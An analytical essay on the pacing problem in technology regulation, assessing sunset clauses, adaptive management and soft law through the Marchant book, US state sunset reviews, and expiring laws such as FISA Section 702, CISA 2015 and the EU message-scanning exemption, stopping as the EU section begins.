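# The pacing problem and its proposed remedies: sunset clauses, adaptive management and soft law

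## What the book argues: technology speeds up, law slows down

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the laws and ethical norms meant to govern it. As early as 1986, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on scientific matters, warned that technological change was outpacing the legal structure around it. Researchers at Arizona State University later studied the problem in the Pacing Project, funded by the university's centre for applied ethics and the National Science Foundation. The project led to a book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), with 13 chapters on how the gap arises and what might close it. Gary Marchant teaches law, Braden Allenby teaches engineering, and Joseph Herkert writes on engineering ethics.

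The book's tools include sunset clauses, adaptive management and soft law. A sunset clause ends a law, rule or agency on a set date unless the legislature or regulator renews it. In adaptive management, which comes from ecology, officials treat a policy as an experiment, monitor its effects, adjust it, and repeat the cycle. Soft law covers codes, standards, commitments and guidelines that set expectations but that a government cannot directly enforce.

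The book's vocabulary is still in use. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) cites the book and applies the term "pacing problem" to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

### From faster technology to slower law

Marchant makes the legal argument in chapter 2, which he wrote alone, and begins with figures on technological growth. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every 12 months. He later relaxed this to 18 to 24 months, and computing kept to that pace for nearly fifty years. The cost of sequencing DNA fell by a factor of 100,000 in about a decade. GenBank, a public database, held 606 genetic sequences in 1982 and more than 108 million in 2009. Patent applications worldwide grew far more slowly than transistor counts, by an average of 4.7% a year between 1995 and 2005, but this was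 still well above the 1.99% average from 1883 to 1959.

These figures measure speed and volume in particular fields. The book's argument depends on how often new technologies create problems that courts or legislatures cannot handle, which none of the figures measures. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, remarks in chapter 6 that the pace of technological change is difficult to measure.

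Marchant argues that legislators write statutes as if circumstances will not change, and that the institutions that could correct those statutes are getting slower.

His textbook case of a static statute is the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Earlier amendments had failed to make the states meet federal air-quality standards, so Congress imposed duties that grew heavier the further a state was from meeting the ozone standard and the longer it needed to get there. Congress tied these duties to the standard then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour, and made no provision for a different one. Yet the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review that standard every five years and revise it where appropriate. In 1997 the EPA changed both the stringency and the form of the standard. The scheme of duties no longer made sense, and a good deal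 of litigation and regulatory repair followed.

Marchant examines the law's slowness in each of the three branches of government. Legislatures can take up only a small share of the issues before them, and they tend to choose based on headlines and urgency. A subject often reaches the agenda only after a disaster, and may then wait years or decades to be taken up again. By 2008 every US environmental statute had passed its deadline for reauthorisation by Congress. The statutes stayed in force anyway, so a renewal date without an expiry evidently did little to get legislators to revisit them.

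Rulemaking has slowed as agencies have had to meet more analytical, procedural and judicial demands, a problem administrative lawyers call ossification. A US agency normally makes a rule by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and then issuing a final text. Congress, the White House and the courts have added cost-benefit analyses, environmental assessments and further reviews to this process. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) writes that agency lawyers draft with an imagined lawsuit in mind and can veto whatever they think a judge would strike down, and that officials then avoid formal rules where they can. They rely instead on guidance documents and informal enforcement, for which the public finds it harder to hold them to account.

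Courts are slow partly by design, since judges follow precedent to keep the law predictable. In 2001, the appeals court in the antitrust case against Microsoft noted that it was judging conduct that was six years old, and that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

The Delaney Clause shows both faults. In 1958 Congress, prompted by Representative James Delaney of New York, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or, after tests, in animals. Carcinogens then seemed to be rare substances that manufacturers could keep out of food altogether. Scientists soon found that at least half of all chemicals appeared to cause some form of cancer in test animals at very high doses, and that almost every additive, like most natural foods, contained traces of some potential carcinogen. The EPA and the Food and Drug Administration tried to exempt additives whose risk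 was trivial, but courts repeatedly refused, insisting that only Congress could change the rule. Congress did so in 1996, decades after scientists knew the rule was untenable.

Both cases are good evidence that legislators write laws as if the world won't change, but weaker evidence that technological change is accelerating. Toxicology overtook the Delaney Clause early on, and Congress was responsible for the decades of delay that followed. A revision that Congress itself had scheduled made the ozone provisions outdated. A legislature could have made either mistake even if technology had advanced at a steady pace.

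### Nine remedies in three groups

Marchant closes the chapter with nine possible remedies:

1. Faster rulemaking, for example "direct final" rules, which an agency issues without prior comment and withdraws if substantial opposition arrives.
2. Self-regulation by industry under an agency's supervision.
3. New statutes on particular subjects, such as the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998.
4. Specialised technology courts, which Michigan and Maryland had taken steps to create.
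5. Sunset clauses.
6. Compulsory periodic reviews.
7. Independent bodies, such as ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names.
8. Adaptive management.
9. Principles-based regulation, in which the regulator states general principles and firms work out the detail. British financial regulators had gone furthest with it.

He offers these only as possibilities. His example of periodic review is California's 1990 mandate for zero-emission vehicles, which state regulators re-examined every two years. The reviews let regulators adjust to what carmakers could build, but also produced instability, uncertainty and strategic behaviour by the companies.

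In chapter 13, the conclusion, Marchant sorts the book's proposals into three groups. Adaptive governance means designing rules from the start for frequent re-evaluation and change, and he includes both sunset clauses and adaptive management in this group. Soft law is for technologies that move too fast for agencies to write effective rules. Its makers can adopt and revise it quickly, and governments can turn it into regulation later. Institutional reform ranges from adding an "early warning officer" to an existing agency to creating an entirely new regulator.

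### Why he does not rely on slowing technology

All those remedies are meant to make law quicker or more flexible. Regulators can also close the gap by slowing technology down, usually under the precautionary principle, which holds a new technology back until somebody has shown it to be adequately safe. Marchant grants that the principle has historical support. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a study for the European Union, documented 14 cases, including asbestos and leaded petrol, in which governments and companies ignored signs of danger, eventually harming public health and often the industry itself.

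He still rejects the precautionary principle as the main answer, partly because it is vague. Dozens of versions exist, and none specifies how much evidence of harm should trigger action, what proof of safety a manufacturer owes, how much risk is acceptable, or how to count a technology's benefits. Ignoring benefits matters because delay can also do harm. When he wrote, nanotechnology carried uncertain risks but also promised safer cancer treatments and ways of cleaning up hazardous waste, so one could invoke precaution to restrict it or to promote it. He also doubts that the principle is workable, since on his reading of history societies rarely stop technologies with large economic, psychological or military value. He leaves room for "reasonable precaution" as one part of governance.

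Proposals made in 2026 to pause advanced AI, or to limit how capable it may become, revive the option of slowing the technology down. The case for them depends on whether the possible harm is grave enough to outweigh the benefits lost through delay, a judgement Marchant declined to make about nanotechnology. His doubt about feasibility applies fully to these proposals, because AI has great economic and military value.

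### How well the diagnosis holds up

Marchant acknowledges exceptions but argues that the general problem remains. Waiting to regulate can be wise while a technology's direction and risks are unclear, because early rules may lock in an inferior design. He thought it premature to regulate nanotechnology at the time, when even a suitable definition was uncertain. People also want law to be stable, and he cites Chief Justice Warren Burger's view that law has no duty to keep fully in step with science. Sometimes law even gets ahead of the science. In the early litigation over silicone breast implants, judges and juries had to rule on safety before there was adequate data.

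It is harder to show that the gap is growing, as the book's title says, than to show that it exists. "There has always been a pacing problem," the Yale bioethicist Wendell Wallach writes in The Bridge (2018), though he too worries about the speed of change today. For the gap to grow, technology must be accelerating, law must be slowing, or both. The argument that law is slowing relies heavily on ossification.

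Some agencies appear to have slowed badly, but whether rulemaking has slowed across government remains unsettled. Marchant acknowledges disputes over the extent and causes of ossification but insists that the burden on agencies has risen dramatically. He points to a marked slowdown at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and an apparent retreat from rulemaking at the federal road safety agency. A heavier burden does not by itself prove that agencies make fewer rules or take longer over them. After the book appeared, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* tested the claim empirically, and in 2012 the legal scholar Richard Pierce responded with *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. Dickinson, writing 14 years later, still describes structural delay as the dominant view among administrative-law scholars.

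A different difficulty is that "lag" runs several troubles together. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, separated four of them, and Marchant adopts her list:

- A new technology may carry risks that no law restrains. In 2004 the President's Council on Bioethics reported that no public authority in the United States was responsible for overseeing how new reproductive technologies moved from experiment to clinic.
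- Existing law may apply, but nobody can say how. American courts have disagreed over whether a human embryo in a laboratory is property.
- An existing rule may catch too much or too little. The Delaney Clause caught far too much.
- A rule may become obsolete. Congress passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act in 1984 to stop the copying of chip designs; methods of design and manufacture changed, and chipmakers have brought few cases under it.

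This distinction affects the choice of remedy. A sunset clause can remove a rule that works badly or has outlived its purpose, but it cannot help when the problem is that no rule exists.

Bennett Moses had also questioned the premise in an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, noting that people who say law cannot keep up seldom define what keeping up would mean. Most new technology doesn't require the law to catch up, because ordinary law already covers what people do with it, including murder with a novel device.

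Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, takes that observation much further, arguing that general law can usually handle new technology and that statutes aimed at particular technologies do much of the harm. For example, ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson argues that existing law can address this seemingly new kind of wrong because liability for defamation requires publication and fault but has never required a human author. A company may therefore be liable if the falsehood results from a defective design, or if the company learns of it and keeps publishing. For self-driving cars, he relies in the same way on product liability and negligence. He admits that these are harder to apply when nobody can tell whether code, training data or some interaction between systems caused a crash. He suggests that courts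 could then impose liability without proof of fault or leave the injured person to bear the loss.

His main example of the problem with technology-specific law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 with hackers in mind, when computers were still unfamiliar, and ten years later extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. The Act made it an offence to "exceed authorized access", and once office workers had computers, prosecutors and employers could argue that breaking a workplace policy counted. The Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons in a database he was entitled to use.

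The episode supports Dickinson on the danger of writing a technology into a statute. It is also plainly a pacing problem, a term he uses himself, citing Marchant. But it is awkward for his preferred remedy, which is to have courts adapt the law, because by his own account the lower courts disagreed about this Act for decades before the Supreme Court took it up.

Another reply is that some technologies have no applicable law to fall back on. Marchant lists embryo screening, stem cell research and new forms of surveillance among those that developed without any comprehensive legal framework. Bennett Moses's chapter gives the example of three doctors associated with the University of California at Irvine who were accused of using patients' embryos without consent. Prosecutors believed they could not charge theft, because embryos were not "property". The one doctor still in the country was eventually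 convicted of mail fraud over errors on insurance forms. In response, California created a specific offence, but it came too late to apply to the doctors.

Bennett Moses does not think this justifies special statutes. She thinks property law could have handled much of the dispute if lawyers had been willing to apply it to embryos. She warns that narrow rules leave gaps, cost more to run, date quickly and are easier for organised interests to bend in their favour, a list that overlaps with Dickinson's. She advises deciding case by case, using a broad law with tailored exceptions where that would work. This is more defensible than a general presumption for or against new statutes. Courts applying general law mostly act after the injury, which is tolerable for libel but much less so for widespread or irreversible harms.

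## How sunset clauses work and what happens when they fall due

A permanent law stays in force until a legislature repeals it, whereas a law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it. The two laws may be otherwise identical, but Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that this difference matters a great deal because it is so hard to pass anything through a legislature. Committees, either chamber or the president can stop a bill, which makes it difficult to repeal a permanent law or renew a temporary one.

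When the First U.S. Congress debated a sunset clause for the Impost Act, a revenue law, some members thought it unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the Act. Elbridge Gerry argued that without the clause, the president or a single house could block repeal. James Madison's proposal to include the clause passed. Alexander Hamilton had already made a similar argument for the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, saying it would force Congress to reconsider the army regularly and vote on it in front of the voters.

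### The case for expiry dates

Gersen's theory is mainly about information. Legislators usually know more at the renewal date than they did when they passed the law, so a second decision lets them correct the first. Venture capitalists use the same method when they finance a new company in stages and keep the option to stop.

He thinks this is particularly useful after a new danger comes to light. People tend to overestimate risks that are vivid or recent, and they press politicians to act at once. A temporary law lets the legislature respond without a long commitment, and by the deadline some of the fear may have passed. Sunsets may also make lobbyists more honest, because a group that has misled legislators must come back to them at renewal, when the legislators can punish it.

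Gersen notes that if the first decision was probably right, a sunset makes the legislature spend time and effort again to keep a good law, and gives opponents a scheduled chance to end it. Legislators may also examine a bill less closely because it is temporary, in which case better information at renewal may not help much. He finds no general answer to whether temporary laws take more resources to pass and maintain than permanent ones. He therefore recommends sunsets only in fields where uncertainty is high.

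Lyn Gaudet and Gary Marchant apply this argument to emerging technology in chapter 11 of the book by Marchant and colleagues. A sunset clause lets a legislature experiment and adjust, and it keeps early mistakes about a technology from becoming permanent law. Gaudet and Marchant cite the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which in 1997 proposed a ban on human cloning that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

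Critics object that expiring laws make it hard to plan. Gaudet and Marchant reply that confidence in a permanent law is of little use if the law rests on outdated facts. That is true of outdated laws, but sunset clauses also make the future of good laws uncertain. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) give the example of tax credits for renewable energy, whose expiry dates may deter the long-term investment the credits need to work.

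### Renewal without review

Gaudet and Marchant admit that Congress has often met the formal requirements of temporary legislation while ignoring its purpose. Congress can extend a law without examining whether it still works. They conclude that a sunset clause needs a "hammer", a provision that forces a substantive review, but they do not design one.

Underhill and Ayres describe the conditional sunset, under which a law expires unless an evaluation finds that it has worked. They also note legal scholar Yair Listokin's suggestion that expiry could bring a deliberately bad law into force, to give legislators a reason to act. But a legislature willing to renew a law without meaningful review can also use the renewal to remove the evaluation requirement or the threat of a bad replacement law.

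The book's main example of renewal without review is the Clean Water Act. Chapter 11 wrongly states that Congress must reauthorise the Act every five years and gives it "rubber stamp approval" whenever it would otherwise expire. The Act's central duty, not to discharge pollutants into the waters it covers without a permit, has no end date. Only the authorisations to spend money on grants and programmes run out. Most did so in the early 1990s, after the last major overhaul of the Act in 1987, and Congress kept appropriating the money. The Act's five-year limit applies to individual discharge permits.

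Chapter 2 is more accurate when it lists every US environmental statute as overdue for reauthorisation. Congress mostly left the Clean Water Act alone rather than routinely renewing it every five years. The example therefore illustrates how a permanent law ages and provides no evidence of how legislators behave when a law is about to expire.

Two American sunset clauses had different outcomes. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years and told the attorney general to study the effect on violent and drug-trafficking crime. Some members proposed making the ban permanent, but it lapsed in 2004. The lapse alone is not enough to tell whether legislators thought the ban useless or just could not agree. The PATRIOT Act, the antiterrorism law of 2001, came up for renewal soon afterwards, and this time the deadline did prompt a debate about the law. Gersen recounts that the debate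 was intense, and that Congress gave itself three more months in late 2005 before renewing most of the expiring provisions in March 2006.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the quality of renewal. Let q be the chance that a law is outdated when its deadline arrives. Let r be the chance that the legislature acts in time, whether to repeal an outdated permanent law or to renew a temporary law that is still good. Let O be the harm from keeping an outdated law, and L the harm from losing a good one.

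A permanent law causes a loss when it is outdated and nobody repeals it. A sunset causes a loss when the law is good and nobody renews it. The expected losses are:

- permanent law: q(1 − r)O
- law with a sunset: (1 − q)(1 − r)L

The factor (1 − r) cancels out, so the sunset does better whenever q is greater than L/(O + L). If O is 10 and L is 20, the threshold is two thirds. Someone who thinks it twice as bad to lose a good law as to keep an outdated one should want a sunset only if the law has better than two-to-one odds of being outdated by the deadline.

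If the legislature renews a share s of outdated laws without review, the sunset's loss rises by qsO. With q = 0.8, r = 0.7 and s = 0.3, the permanent law loses 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4. The sunset loses 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.2 from good laws that lapse and 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4 from outdated laws renewed without review, for a total of 3.6. The sunset does worse even though q is well above two thirds. With the other numbers unchanged, it does better only if the legislature renews fewer than 15% of outdated laws without review.

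The arithmetic treats the lapse of an outdated law as harmless, which assumes that having no law is better than having an outdated one. Gaudet and Marchant say something close to this when they write that obsolete regulation can be as bad as none, or worse. The Delaney Clause is an example. But the assumption fails, and expiry causes a loss, whenever an outdated law still gives some protection and no replacement is ready. The ozone provisions of the Clean Air Act referred to a superseded standard, yet few people would have preferred to have no limits on smog while Congress worked out new ones. The illustration also leaves out the cost of carrying out reviews, which mattered a good deal in the American states.

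### Four decades of state reviews

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Members of Congress introduced more than 70 sunset bills in 1975 and 1976, but Congress never adopted a general scheme. The state laws mostly set end dates for agencies and licensing boards, with a review before each date, so they are indirect evidence about the book's proposal, which concerns rules that technology has made outdated.

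Many states soon lost interest. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey by Richard Kearney, which found that 12 states had given up their reviews. The reasons included cost, lobbying, low public participation and disappointment that so few agencies had closed. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports that, of the 45 states that answered another survey, 32 had tried a sunset process by 2001 but only 16 still had one. South Carolina had ended its programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than the state gained from eliminating programmes. Nevada's legislature, however, created a new sunset committee in 2011, the same year that Florida abolished its sunset law, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*.

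*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) gives the best count of outcomes, covering 505 recent reviews from 11 states. The states ended 104 (21%) of the boards or laws under review. Ohio accounts for most of these. It ended 79 in 274 reviews, and it reviews an unusual number of small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the figure is about 11%. Texas ended 14 of 79, while Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended none of the 48 bodies they reviewed.

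Although few reviews end in termination, some lead to significant changes. Baugus and Bose also looked at 15 review reports, a sample they call unscientific, and found that seven led to renewal with significant changes and five to renewal with none. In Maryland, reviewers concluded that the state should keep regulating electrologists, who remove hair permanently with an electric current, but that there were too few of them to support their own licensing board. The legislature abolished the board and gave its work to a committee under the Board of Nursing.

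However, Baugus and Bose estimate that each review took several hundred to several thousand hours of work. They also cite a dissertation in which Jonathan Waller found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Texas

Texas has had its system since 1977, and it comes closest to imposing an automatic consequence if legislators don't act. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), state law sets a date on which each agency ends unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. The commission has ten legislators and two members of the public, and there are 134 bodies on its schedule. Each agency first evaluates itself. The commission's staff then do their own review, taking confidential comments from the public, and publish a report. They must start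 with whether the state still needs the agency, then work through criteria set by statute, including a recent one on how the agency oversees any AI systems it uses. After a public hearing, the commission votes on recommendations, which go into a bill.

This procedure makes renewal without review difficult, because the review comes before the vote. Some bodies, such as river authorities, are reviewed but do not face abolition.

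The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that, in 603 reviews since 1977, Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and abolished another 54 while transferring or merging their functions. The commission puts the total savings and revenue gains at $1.1 billion, a return of $17 for every dollar the state has spent on the commission since 1985.

Those savings are partly forecasts. For the 2025 session, the commission expects about $135 million in net savings over five years. Its staff attribute more than $147 million to one change, which requires the prison department to place inmates in rehabilitation programmes sooner. Without that estimate, the session would have shown a net cost. The figures also count everything that followed from a review, including improvements a legislature could have made without threatening to close anything.

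Texas also used the default on purpose in the 2025 session. The sunset commission had found the state's Lottery Commission passive and without a clear plan for its future. Legislators declined to pass the bill that would have continued the agency, and used a separate bill to move the lottery and charitable bingo to the state's licensing department. When Texas closes an agency, its work usually continues.

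### Did sunsets make the states richer?

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt make a much larger claim in *An Iridescent Sunset*, a 2025 article in the Journal of Regulatory Economics. They compared how incomes changed between 1963 and 2022 in states that adopted sunset laws and in states that did not. In Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, an American think tank, adoption is associated with a rise in real GDP per person of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. The gains taper off after about five years. Quandt's explanation is that the first round of reviews clears out a backlog of low-value agencies, and later rounds become routine as agencies learn how to survive them.

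Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for such policies in the states. The institute's *New Research* gives a range of 27 to 60% for sunsets on agencies and calls the study the most rigorous test to date. The more cautious Archbridge summary reports that some groups of adopting states show small or even negative effects, and that the average is meaningfully smaller without the states that lack a good match.

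An effect of 27% is very hard to believe, because the laws closed only a few boards and Waller could not detect an effect even on state budgets. Most adopting states also passed their laws within six years of one another, when oil prices were transforming the economies of several of them, including Texas, Alaska and Louisiana. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the laws from that of oil prices by comparing state incomes.

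The result for Tennessee is more modest but more relevant to technology law, because its sunset applies to rules. Since 1991, new administrative rules there have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them. The paper compares Tennessee with a weighted mix of states that had resembled it and estimates a gain of about $3,000 per person. New Hampshire and Utah, which also put expiry dates on rules, showed gains too small or uncertain to count, so the three states together offer weak support for a general policy.

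### Whether temporary laws really end

In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, Bar-Siman-Tov describes a study of Israel's parliament in which most of the temporary laws expired, although scholars often assume that sunset laws rarely do. Temporary laws rose from 3.49% of all laws passed in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth.

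That is good evidence that a sunset clause can end a law, but it doesn't show that legislators learned anything in the meantime. Bar-Siman-Tov found that the use of temporary laws in practice fitted poorly with the theory that they serve as experiments or as a means to better regulation. A legislature may put an end date on a law simply because it expects the problem to be short-lived.

### Whether a date wins support

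Politicians often add a sunset clause to help a bill pass. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel studied 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. Underhill and Ayres report that 13% of the bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. Using a statistical model, Fagan and Bilgel estimate that including a sunset increases a bill's chance of passing by about 60%. Part of the raw gap probably arises because routine extensions and spending measures tend to have time limits and also tend to pass.

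Underhill and Ayres tested the effect directly in a 2019 survey experiment. Each of 1,639 American adults read about one proposed law, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The researchers randomly varied whether the law leaned liberal, conservative or neither, and whether it had no sunset, an ordinary five-year sunset or a conditional one. Participants then rated their support on a seven-point scale.

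Neither the ordinary nor the conditional sunset clause raised support overall. Both raised support for conservative laws, mainly because liberals became more willing to accept them, but conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal laws. The paper calls this a "sucker" effect. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it, because the sample leaned liberal, the experiment was too small to test the political groups separately with confidence, and the participants were not legislators. The conditional sunset did no better than the ordinary one, so the promise of evaluation does not seem to have increased support.

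### Expiry dates for whole bodies of rules

Australia sets a sunset date for most rules that ministers and agencies make under Acts of Parliament. Under the Legislation Act 2003, such a rule ends on the first 1 April or 1 October after it has been registered for ten years. An agency that wants to keep the rule must normally make it again, which gives Parliament a new chance to reject it. The attorney-general can postpone the date for a limited period, for example to let an agency review related rules together, and some classes of rule are exempt. The first rules fell due in 2015. Rules are unlikely to lapse by accident, because agencies have long notice and the date can be postponed, but an agency can still meet the deadline by reissuing the old text with few changes.

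President Trump's executive order of 9 April 2025 on energy rules allowed far less time. It told the EPA, the Department of Energy and other agencies to amend their regulations under a list of energy and environmental statutes by 30 September, so that existing rules would expire one year later. An agency could extend a rule by up to five years at a time after inviting comments on its costs and benefits. Each agency had to write the expiry date into its own regulations before any of its rules could expire under the order. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission responded in October 2025 with a direct final rule covering some of its regulations.

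The worked example used the same probability, r, for the repeal of an outdated permanent rule and the renewal of a good expiring one. A one-year deadline for so many rules lowers the chance that agencies renew the good ones in time but doesn't affect the chance of repeal, which weakens the case for a sunset clause. If most of the rules are still sound, the agencies must review them all within the year, renew them unexamined or let them expire.

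## Sunset clauses in technology and AI law

Legislatures have put expiry dates on several laws about surveillance, cybersecurity, online platforms and AI. These laws test the book's proposal more directly than state reviews of licensing boards do, because the technology keeps changing while they are in force. The table shows each law's status in early December 2026.

| Law | What was to end, and when | Was there a real review? | Did legislators update the text for new technology? | Did it lapse? |
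|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (US, 2008) | Power to collect foreigners' communications without a court order for each target; last due in June 2026 | Yes, in 2018 and 2024 | Yes, in 2024 | Yes, on 12 June 2026, but collection can continue until March 2027 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (US, 2015) | Legal protection for companies that share data on cyber threats; 30 September 2025, now 11 December 2026 | Auditors reported regularly, but Congress passed no reforms | No | Twice, for six weeks and then for a few days |
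| Regulation 2021/1232 (EU, 2021) | Exemption letting platforms scan messages for child abuse material; August 2024, then 3 April 2026, now April 2028 | Yes, of its scope, in 2026 | Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted chats | Yes, from April to July 2026 |
| AB 1215 (California, 2019) | Ban on facial recognition in police body cameras; 1 January 2023 | The Act required none | No | Yes |
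| AI Policy Act (Utah, 2024) | Disclosure duties and a state AI office; May 2025, now July 2027 | Partly, after less than a year | Yes, in 2025 | No |
| Limit on replacing state workers with AI (New York) | The limit itself; July 2028 | Not yet due | Not yet due | No |
| Draft bill on state AI laws (US, June 2026) | Bar on state laws about AI model development; after three years | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force |

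### Section 702: amendments won at the deadline

Section 702 let American intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from US phone and internet companies. A special court approved the agencies' procedures for up to a year at a time but did not approve each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. The agencies also pick up messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI can search the collected data for Americans' communications without a warrant. Civil liberties groups object mainly to those searches.

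Congress has set a new end date each time it has renewed Section 702, and has generally used renewals to amend the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2012 renewal changed only the date. The next, in January 2018, required the attorney general to adopt rules for searching the data and limited the FBI's searches. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) counts 56 changes in the 2024 renewal, including a complete ban on collecting messages that merely mention a target. Congress also required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before most searches for Americans' data.

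In the same renewal, Congress expanded the government's powers. It allowed the agencies to collect intelligence on international drug trafficking, and it extended the duty to cooperate to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. This extension updated the law for changed technology, but critics of the programme had not sought it.

The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 Act does not explain the whole drop, because the approval rules it made law were already internal FBI procedures. Still, the sunset deadline helped critics obtain binding limits on a power the government badly wanted to keep.

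However, Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) describes how members of both parties held out in April for a warrant requirement. Congress passed a 10-day extension and then a 45-day one. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats refused to extend the power again, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Because the dispute about the law had become tied to a dispute about who would run the agencies, the lapse is weak evidence of whether Congress thought the programme worked.

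It also had little immediate effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals remain in force until they expire, and companies must keep complying with orders under them. The court reportedly issued its latest one-year approval in March 2026, and the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that this approval lasts until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, supported by probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

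This transition rule prevents a sudden loss of intelligence. It also weakens the deadline, since legislators can miss it and still have nine months before collection stops. In November, the government asked Congress to restore the section. Some members wanted to add it to the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on intelligence were pressing for renewal before the newly elected Congress took office. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding it when negotiators from the two chambers merge their texts, because members would have little chance to debate it or vote on a warrant requirement. Congress had not decided by mid-November.

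### A cybersecurity law that few people wanted to end

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats with the government and one another. The Act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing, antitrust liability and public disclosure of what they shared. Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, partly so that lawmakers would revisit these protections as threats and technology changed.

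There was plenty of material for a review, because the Act requires inspectors general, the internal auditors of federal agencies, to report on it every two years. According to a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewers in 2023 found that agencies were removing personal information before they shared data. But four days before the deadline, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the number of organisations using the government's automated sharing system had fallen by 65% since 2020.

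Congress nevertheless let the law lapse on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. It revived the law on 12 November, let it lapse again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, and then extended it to September. A stopgap funding bill later moved the date to 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). None of these extensions updated the Act's definitions.

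Both parties support a long extension, but Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, as the obstacle. He wants the bill to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, a separate issue from sharing threat data. A deadline gives bargaining power to anyone who can block renewal, even if their demand doesn't concern the expiring law.

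The harm to companies' sharing appears modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which companies exchange threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, though uncertainty may have put off new participants. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, describes larger effects during the first lapse. The security chief of a health-sector sharing group saw less willingness to give the government information, and a software industry official said companies were consulting lawyers more often before sharing. These are impressions from people who want the law renewed, and nobody has published a count of what companies held back. The number of users of the automated system began falling years before the first lapse, so the lapse cannot explain most of the decline.

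An outdated text may do more harm. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Its definitions do not explicitly cover industrial control systems or the routers that connect networks, both of which attackers now target. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need for AI, but he wants Congress to add distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to Bureaucracy Times' account of a November 2026 GAO report, experts said uncertainty over liability makes companies reluctant to share information about AI tools.

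CNAS concludes that Congress should make the core of the law permanent because the sunset has brought "no productive reform and repeated lapses". It notes that the 2022 law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents has no expiry date. Permanence does not guarantee speed, however, since the rule that would put that law's reporting duties into effect missed an October 2025 deadline and was still under White House review in November 2026. Daniel prefers a medium-term extension of the present text, which would give Congress time to negotiate an update without the threat of another lapse.

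### Scanning private messages in the EU

EU privacy law normally forbids messaging services to scan their users' private messages. Regulation 2021/1232 made a temporary exception for services that choose to look for child sexual abuse material. The exception was meant to last until the EU adopted a permanent law on the subject. The EU extended it in 2024 because that law was not ready, and the law was still not ready by the next deadline.

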